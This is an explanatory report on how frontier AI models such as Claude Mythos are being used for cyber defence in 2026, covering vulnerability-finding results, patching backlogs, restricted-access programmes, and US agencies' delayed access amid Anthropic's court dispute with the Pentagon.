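# Why public bodies and under-resourced companies struggle to use frontier AI for cyber defence

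## Which defenders are held back, and what are they missing?

Cyber defence means protecting computer systems from people who want to steal from them, spy on them or shut them down. Much of the work is finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. Since about 2025, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have become very good at finding these flaws and fairly good at proposing repairs. Defenders, the organisations and teams that protect their own or other people's systems, do not all benefit equally. Large technology companies have scanned their products with the strongest models since spring 2026, but many public bodies, hospitals, utilities and small firms cannot get those models, cannot pay for them, cannot get them approved, or cannot act on the results.

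Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, is one of the better-placed defenders. It was among about 50 organisations given early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic kept from general release because of its hacking ability. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress update from May, reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in the systems its service depends on, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the same model.

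Small water utilities are at the other end of the range. Mischa Beckett, who directs threat intelligence at the contractor GDIT, told StateScoop (2026) that some plants have four or five employees, none of whom necessarily knows anything about information technology or security (*States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds*). The computers that control pumps, valves and other physical equipment, known as operational technology, may also be 25 or 30 years old. Engineers installed them before anyone thought of connecting them to the internet. A plant like this has no product code to scan and no one who could judge the results.

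### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using it, such as an input that corrupts a program's memory so that it runs the attacker's commands. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Flaws can go unnoticed for many years. Anthropic's April 2026 launch announcement, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

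Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free, open-source cryptography library used in billions of devices. It built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials by which a device recognises, say, a bank's website. A fake site would have looked genuine. After such a discovery, Anthropic's staff or one of six outside security firms validates the finding. They reproduce it, rate its severity again, check whether a fix already exists and write a report to the software's maintainers, who then write and release a patch. The finder customarily keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that happens sooner, so that users have time to update.

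wolfSSL's maintainers have patched the flaw. But a device that contains the old version stays open until its manufacturer ships the new one and its owner installs it, and this last step is where some of the worst known failures happened. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, retell the case of Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious vulnerability. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, and staff patched their systems within days, except for one old application that nobody had on a list. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stayed for 76 days. They took records on about 148 million Americans. The WannaCry attack of the same year, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion, also used a flaw for which a patch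 had existed for two months.

### Which steps AI has made faster

Finding vulnerabilities is the part of cyber defence that has changed the most. By late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and several partners told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Anthropic repeated the total on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it admitted about 150 more organisations to the project. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, reported at least 129,000 verified findings of all severities by Anthropic's partners from April to July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had added 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

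Severity counts depend a good deal on who rates the flaws. By May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They judged about 91% to be real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62%.

Validation has sped up less. A model that can build an exploit saves some work by showing that a flaw is real, but independent human review is still the slowest step. Anthropic has sent well over half of its reports to maintainers without that review. It keeps a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026), and the counts for 2 November 2026 show which steps have a backlog.

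| Stage | What it means | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every crash or suspected flaw the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Outside security firms examined it | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | The firms judged it real | 6,009 |
| Reported | Maintainers received a report (3,225 came without outside review) | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Patched | Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

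Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic adds that a released fix may not be widely installed, and it has no count of installations.

The security company VulnCheck (2026) judged the same record much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 new ones in two months, while the models added nearly 12,000 findings. Attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The low number of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because keeping flaws private until someone fixes them should produce few attacks. *Glasswing*, by the German site KIberblick (2026), also fairly objected that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly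 patches never enter the ledger.

VulnCheck's point about who does the checking is better supported. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans and sends the reports to maintainers to validate. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, with nine still waiting. Security firms, by contrast, confirmed 94% of reviewed findings as real. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix as real findings.

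How quickly flaws are patched depends on who owns the code. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in the three weeks after its launch in spring 2026. In open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the work, maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, though many of those reports were only weeks old. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. AI can draft the patch, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) specifies that a person must approve every patch in Claude Security. That rule makes sense because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as shown in work by two security firms cited in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026).

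Releases have grown too. One from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Its customers benefit only if they can keep up, because somebody has to test and install each patch. Anthropic reports no comparable gain in installing patches, and advises the people who run networks to shorten their own testing and deployment times.

### How much of the gain comes from the strongest model

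If older or freely available models find flaws nearly as well as Mythos, a defender without access to it is missing less than it appears from the headline numbers. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index, which placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview directly, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

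The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. No public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws that software makers had published. At 21 prominent organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later found that June's count across the wider catalogue was more than three and a half times the record from before the Mythos announcement. But spending had also jumped. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free usage, and a company that searches much harder will find more flaws with almost any decent model. In an early test on curl's code, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier flatly denied that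 Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

Evidence from open-weight models also suggests that defenders who cannot get the best model still have something useful to work with. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small ones could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This does not show that they match Mythos, because recognising a flaw that someone else has already located is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

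Epoch AI saw a likely practical advantage in Mythos Preview's fewer false alarms and better ranking of flaws by severity, both of which save staff time. An elite security team has people to sort through false alarms, but a town with one IT officer does not, so the defenders least likely to get the strongest model may be those who would gain most from its precision.

### Leading-edge and trailing-edge organisations

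Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organisations, which take cyber risk seriously and can change their defences quickly, from trailing-edge ones, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to patch. Their leading-edge examples are mostly big technology companies such as Google, which used AI to find a bug in the SQLite database engine and got it patched before the code was released. By their account, most companies fall well short of the leading edge. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

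A large company can still have weak defences. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, one of which had warned it about its patching years before the breach. Technically advanced companies can be breached too, as Microsoft was in 2023 by attackers linked to the Chinese government.

Most small utilities and small local governments are at the trailing edge, as are many small firms. Hospitals and larger utilities vary more, and many depend on security products from outside vendors. Central government agencies are harder to classify. The US National Security Agency knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years before anyone else did, while the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the files of federal employees, suffered a huge breach that investigators blamed partly on weak management and internal politics.

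Volunteer software maintainers do not fit well into either group, public bodies or under-resourced companies. Some, like curl's, maintain code that has been scrutinised more than most commercial products. They lack time, and several have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

### What has to be in place before AI protects anything

A defender needs permission to use a capable model. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. The Hacker News described a test in which Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped all 50 tasks at the first prompt when the user had no special approval. Anthropic wrote in June, when it had about 200 partners, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Defenders can use open-weight models without such permission.

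A public body usually also needs an official decision that the product is safe enough for it to use. In the US federal government, a programme called FedRAMP handles this assessment for cloud services. The body also needs funding. StateScoop reported that 65% of US state technology chiefs' budgets include money for protecting critical infrastructure at the state's own agencies, but only 31% fund local governments and special districts, the small public bodies that often run water systems.

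The defender also needs people who can check a finding, test a patch and install it without stopping the pumps. Even Anthropic's well-staffed partners have struggled with this. When Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission in October, it conceded that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and described severe resource shortages among infrastructure defenders and open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026).

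Finally, defenders need the legal right to inspect and change the code they rely on. Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, but a water utility owns hardly any of the code in its control systems, and its contracts may forbid it to reverse-engineer or change that code.

Lacking any one of these can stop a defender. A federal agency with skilled staff and an ample budget may still be waiting for permission or approval. If the four-person water plant had free use of Mythos, it would get a list of flaws that nobody there could understand, in software it has no right to alter. The plant is more likely to benefit if its suppliers scan and fix their own products, but someone there would still have to install the updates.

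## Who may use the strongest models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide for themselves who may use their most capable models for security work. In 2026 each company set up a restricted-access programme that gives approved users either a model unavailable to the public or a public model that refuses fewer of their requests. Competition for places was intense at first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview.

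### Why developers ration access

The safeguards on public models are crude, because they block most cyber work for defenders and attackers alike. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue for a more deliberate policy they call differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. They coined the term in a May 2025 report, eleven months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

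The framework offers developers three approaches:

- **Promote Access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer publishes the model or sells it to anyone, and may also use discounts or early access to reach defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it.
- **Manage Access** suits capabilities of medium risk. Users identify themselves, and the developer gives more to those it has better reason to trust. The maker of an operating system might get the full model, while a small security startup gets a version that can write a demonstration exploit but won't plan an attack campaign.
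- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a model that would give a criminal gang the skills of a state's hackers. Only a few closely vetted organisations may use it.

The choice also depends on the defender. A developer should ask whether an organisation can use the model safely and protect its login details from theft, and how much harm an attack on it would cause. A water utility is badly placed to keep the model secure, but the harm an attack could do is a strong reason to give it access. The framework warns that strict limits could leave schools, hospitals and water utilities even further behind. Its main answer is to favour defenders whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers and security contractors.

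Restricting a model gives defenders an adaptation buffer, which is researchers' term for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During the buffer, the defenders chosen to use the model can find flaws, write patches and get them to users. Afterwards, attackers can look for the flaws that remain. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the buffer to a pandemic lockdown, which cures nobody but keeps cases from arriving faster than hospitals can treat them.

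They also list its drawbacks. A buffer delays the benefits of new models, makes a developer's claims hard to check and divides defenders into those with access and those without. It is also short-lived. They estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so as early as the start of December 2026.

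### Project Glasswing and the government cohort

Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. Anthropic announced it in April with eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; Apple; Cisco; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members could scan their own code and open-source code, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

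The about 150 organisations that joined from June onwards came from more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many were vendors whose software other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

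Anthropic chose these members based on how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic, working with the US government, was still adding critical infrastructure organisations that met strict security controls.

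Both conditions make sense, since a thief who broke into a poorly defended member could steal its access to the model. But together they exclude most small public bodies. A county hospital serves too few people to meet the condition on damage, and the weak security that makes it need help also counts against it. It benefits only if one of its software suppliers is a member. Ee and Kraprayoon noted that the first cohort leaned heavily towards large US firms, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lacked both the money and the staff to use a model. Even CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, got access late.

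Anthropic separately invited US states and other government agencies to join a cyber defence cohort of at most 100 members, with $100,000 in credits for using the model, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). A hundred places would cover every state and leave 50 for other agencies. But the United States has tens of thousands of local governments, so the cohort could reach most of them only if states used their places to help their towns and counties. The credits pay for use of the model, but a state would still need staff to check its output.

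### What applicants must prove now

By the autumn, Anthropic had moved from choosing members towards taking applications, which is closer to Manage Access. In October it widened its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted users fewer refusals on its Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest.

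The November release made it clearer that Anthropic is restricting who can use its model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky cyber and biology work. Mythos has fewer of those blocks, and users have to apply for access. Its prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the Mythos Preview price.

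OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to more people at an earlier stage. The programme started in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that the company was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI now runs the programme as Daybreak, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher tier called Red.

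Google was initially the most secretive of the three. It published neither prices nor selection criteria when it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and makers of widely used software, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

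The table gives the current terms from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | Main conditions | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity check; description of the security work; multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks on incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws |
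| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Background checks; organisation-controlled devices; proof of testing skill | Simulated attacks and exploit writing as well |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review together with the US government; authority to test critical systems | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity and trust checks; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on older general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
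| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval; stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on the newest models; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval |
| Google: Fairwind | Google Cloud customers, governments and security partners | Background check on the organisation; phishing-resistant login; use by internal security teams only | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, including inside CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code |

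Anthropic's lowest tier is the most promising for small defenders. A town's IT officer who regularly does security work can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The login rules may be harder to meet than the identity check. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived access keys. Murphy and Stone cite figures in which most British businesses lacked even ordinary two-factor authentication.

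Red Team Access requires much more paperwork. A company's in-house team may need a recognised security certificate, or a scheme that pays outsiders for finding bugs and has run for at least a year. Government teams have fewer requirements. They must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as a professional qualification. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but is currently taking longer because of demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, but advises that most infrastructure operators don't need that tier.

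OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, is also open to individuals, but approval does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest models listed. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher gets fewer refusals only on older models. OpenAI also warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval.

Google's terms suit an organisation with a security department. A member may give the model only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff, and must track how they use it. The water plant with four employees has no such staff. However, Google lets any Cloud customer run CodeMender with publicly available models.

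Many small organisations buy their security from a contractor, so AI developers' rules on serving clients matter a great deal to them. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service. The contractor's staff must operate the model themselves and give clients only finished work. Anthropic will also approve some defensive products, but not yet any in which customers can write their own prompts. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak users to serve outside customers and refers those who want to do so to a partner programme.

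Some defenders may never need a model of their own. In August Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 into existing security tools. The intended users include teams at hospitals and utilities. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, this limits misuse because users receive only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a suggested patch, and the model rejects requests to steal data. For an organisation without specialists, this is probably more useful than the unrestricted model because someone else has already built it into a product.

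### Does rationing protect the defenders it excludes?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that rationing access favours large, well-known firms, which get the best tools first, while many smaller defenders go without. The size of Glasswing's first members supports this claim. R Street found the same pattern at OpenAI, whose first vetted users of GPT-5.5-Cyber overlapped with Glasswing's members. It also expects AI companies to try to stay in favour with officials by spending money on lawyers and lobbyists that they could have spent on research.

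R Street is less convincing when it argues that restrictions do little to hold attackers back. It relies on AISLE's tests, in which all eight open-weight models detected one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system when shown the relevant code. One of them was a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But if cheap open models matched Mythos, the excluded defenders could use them too and would lose very little. Restrictions would do the harm R Street describes only if the restricted model were much better than open ones for defenders but hardly better for attackers.

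R Street offers a reason why that might be so. Suppose a bank and an attacker have the same model. The bank can scan its private source code, which the attacker cannot see. This is a good argument for organisations that write their own software, but a water plant buys its software, usually without the source code, and an attacker may be able to get a copy of the same product.

Jaya Baloo makes a different case in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* Baloo is chief operating officer and security chief at AISLE, which sells help with fixing vulnerabilities, and she is not independent of the tests R Street cites. She accepts that restrictions can slow the spread of hacking skills to people who lack them, even if they don't stop elite state hackers. But she objects that defenders start from unequal positions. A big company can make up for a missing tool by assigning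 more people, while a small firm or public body has nobody to assign and might have used AI to cover the shortage. She also recalls the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

Open release would not necessarily help the organisations that Baloo rightly says are harmed by restrictions. Attackers would get the models on the same day, and they can act faster because they need only one working exploit and nobody's approval. A defender must find the flaw or wait for a supplier to find it, then test the patch and install it without interrupting the service. Ee and Kraprayoon add that trailing-edge organisations have survived with weak security partly because human attackers were scarce. If AI greatly reduces the effort an attack takes, small hospitals and towns, which are also the slowest to patch, lose that protection.

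This seems to me the best argument for rationing, but it depends on somebody using the delay to protect those places. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for doing so. They wanted governments to help decide which defenders come first, pay for turning models into usable tools, and send engineers to install them. OpenAI also does not expect its vetting to prevent all misuse.

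The terms have also changed since R Street made its case. Anthropic's Defense Access now offers anyone who passes the checks much of what the critics wanted. Their complaint applies better to the remaining restrictions, such as OpenAI offering individuals older models and Google requiring a dedicated security team.

Better evidence could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could give a restricted model and the best freely available one the same code, budget and human help, then count the serious flaws that each finds and that reviewers confirm. A small difference would mean that restricting access does little to hinder or protect defenders. Axios suggested watching whether approved users start to find flaws and build products that others cannot match. That would measure the benefit to defenders but not the danger from attackers. The danger will be easier to judge once a model as capable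 as Mythos is available without safeguards, because researchers can then see whether unskilled groups carry out more successful attacks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable by June 2027 at the latest. It warned that they could release them without safeguards, but did not predict that they would.

Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws reported to them. Much of the buffer time has therefore not yet led to repairs.

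Developers could also publish how many applications they receive and reject, by size and type of organisation. If many towns and hospitals apply and are rejected, the entry rules are holding them back, as R Street and Baloo would expect. If few apply, looser rules would do little for them.

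## Why did US federal agencies get these models late?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a few US government agencies were using it within two weeks. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, was not on Anthropic's first list of users and did not get the model until around 10 June. Technology chiefs elsewhere in government were still asking for it then. The White House gave agencies little guidance, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models.

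### Who had Mythos in the spring

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure sensitive government networks, was an early user of Mythos. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported this on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools were a threat to the country.

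The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, was reportedly testing Mythos too. According to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency was not among the more than 40 organisations allowed to use it. Neither side would comment. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA, which had lost over a third of its staff, had slowed its efforts to get access.

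The omission affected other organisations as well as CISA's own networks. Security teams at banks, power plants and other critical infrastructure often rely on the agency for warnings and for advice on what to fix first, and the agency will find it harder to give that advice about a model it has never used.

The NSA's tests give some idea of what the other agencies were missing. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites a US official who said that government testing with Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, which he attributed to the head of the NSA. But Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026)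 relays a correction from an official, who told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. A red team may start from inside a network that an outside attacker would first have to enter, so the exercise is weaker evidence about real attacks than Warner's remark suggests.

Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating with Anthropic, the company the president had told agencies to stop using. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks about using Mythos across the federal government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials seeking access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also negotiating. According to press reports from around the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of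 Mythos, and NASA was already deploying it.

### What federal technology chiefs complained about

Two months later, technology leaders at many agencies still had no clear direction on getting Mythos or using it on their networks, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, published by the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW on 10 June. Most of the complaints were about Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy.

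Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, a reprint of that report, attributes the complaints to five anonymous people. One described "tremendous frustration" with the office and a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. That person also found it frustrating to watch private companies use the models while many agency technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked". A second person had received no briefing on Mythos. Some technology chiefs wanted to know why they lacked the model, and others wanted instructions for scanning their systems with it. Anthropic held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May. These may have helped, but a company that hopes to sell a model is a poor substitute for an independent government adviser.

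A fourth person was more sympathetic to the White House, saying the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases, though its approach "may not be uniform". Access to Mythos was also "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency would still have to check each flaw the model reported and decide how to respond. The chiefs' interest in the model depended partly on how mature their security already was.

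Some agencies were preparing without it. A third source, who had spoken to at least three of the technology chiefs, said they were working with industry to patch faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more repairs. These measures help against AI-assisted attacks regardless of who finds the flaws. CISA was also planning a directive that would push agencies to deal with the most urgent risks first.

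The anonymity of these sources matters most for the "general prohibition", because the phrase could mean a written ban, a verbal instruction or officials' own reading of the White House's silence. People who feel blocked also have a reason to blame somebody else for their agency's slowness. The cyber director's office did not respond to Nextgov's request for comment.

CISA's experience supports the complaint about missing guidance, though this evidence also comes from anonymous sources. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had received the model about a week earlier. Defense One's copy of the story cites a US official and a second person. The official said the White House had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.

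CISA had waited about nine weeks, roughly a quarter of the lead over open-weight models that Ee and Kraprayoon estimate.

### The dispute over military use

The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon began before Mythos existed and had nothing to do with protecting networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received a high-level authorisation under FedRAMP.

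Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract term that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

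On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

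Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates) the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

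Civilian agencies quickly restricted access to Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on the day of the president's order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, ordered firewall blocks to keep all the department's users from reaching Anthropic's tools.

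Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to go to two courts because there were two designation letters, signed on the same day under different statutes, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other. The court gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over military technology during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

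### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for sensitive national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
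| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Failure to give advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Urgency justified notice afterwards; any breach of the statute was harmless |

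The Pentagon's case came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits.

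Lin found little basis for these fears. Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also confirmed that the company did not object to the operation in question. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and said the same of the government's talks over Mythos. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

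During the case, the government shifted its argument from interference with a running model to the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future one. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of the later argument. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges were willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, because they read the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive. They also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

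Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a military that depends on a model faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk. Every AI developer trains new versions, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

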